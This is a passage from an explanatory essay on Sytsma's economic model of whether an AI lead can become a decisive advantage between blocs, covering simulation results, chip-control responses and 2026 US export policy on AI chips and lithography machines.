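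His model follows the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. With q for the gap in quality and u for the gap in use, the equations are:

change in q per year = bu − dq

change in u per year = rq − su

Copying and imitation close the gaps at rates d and s. Wider use improves the AI at rate b, for example by producing data, and better AI leads to wider use at rate r. If all four rates are positive, the gaps shrink when d × s is larger than b × r and grow when it is smaller. With d and s both at 0.2, the follower catches up if b and r are both 0.1 but falls further behind if they are both 0.3.

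Sytsma describes three routes to a lasting lead:

- **Intelligence explosion.** Better AI speeds up AI research so much that the quality gap widens by itself, which means that d is negative.
- **Development flywheel.** Wider use and better AI reinforce each other faster than the follower can copy.
- **Hardware moat.** The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers, which allow wider use, better AI and still more income.

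Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random settings and initial advantages lasting from 3 to 24 months. In about half of them, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two blocs were heading back toward equality. The intelligence explosion was present in 96 percent of the 100-fold cases. The hardware moat accounted for nearly all the others, and the flywheel alone produced two cases. A shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

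The "about half" figure depends on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so it isn't a probability. For each run, Sytsma picked the yearly rate at which a quality gap grows or shrinks by itself, drawing evenly from between −0.30 and +0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so in roughly 2,500 runs Sytsma assumed that a lead in quality grows by itself. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only 82, about one in eighteen, reached a 100-fold gap.

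The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on Sytsma's guess that a quarter of the leader's speedup in software would survive copying by others. The model leaves out trade in goods, alliances and third countries, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. Trade and copying are the main obstacles in Davidson's argument, so the simulations can't show that a leader would overcome them. They do show that a lead can last without an intelligence explosion, though it rarely becomes extreme within 20 years.

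Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. The follower's strongest policy restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its construction of new hardware. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Limiting where the leader could sell its AI prevented the gap in only 19 percent and under 1 percent of these cases, respectively. Today's American chip controls work in the opposite direction, because the leader is trying to hold back the follower.

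### What spreads in 2026

AI methods spread quickly. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it kept the training method secret but published a chart showing that the model scored higher the longer it reasoned. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Four months later, despite American chip controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and an account of how DeepSeek trained it. But as *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out, catching up in model quality doesn't close the gap in data centers or in how widely an economy uses AI.

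Chips are easier to withhold than ideas, but American policy on them has been inconsistent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to speed up approval of H200 sales.

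In November 2026 the same department tightened its rules. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes new limits on selling AI chips to data centers abroad that rent out computing power. Chinese companies can use such centers without importing any chips. Exporters would need licenses for five more countries: Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire, *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, while members of Congress were asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). At about the same time, the treasury secretary said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no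 further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

This is far from the concerted effort Davidson thinks a country would need. China may still be getting fewer chips than the policy allows, because Nvidia has stopped selling it AI chips even where the US government had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

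The machines that make the chips spread most slowly. Someone who reads a paper on AI training can try the method within weeks, but nobody can build one of these machines from a published description. ASML's most advanced model prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and a light source developed in California. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China. The United States can't make them by itself, and to keep them from China it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, which could ask for a share of the gains from AI in return.
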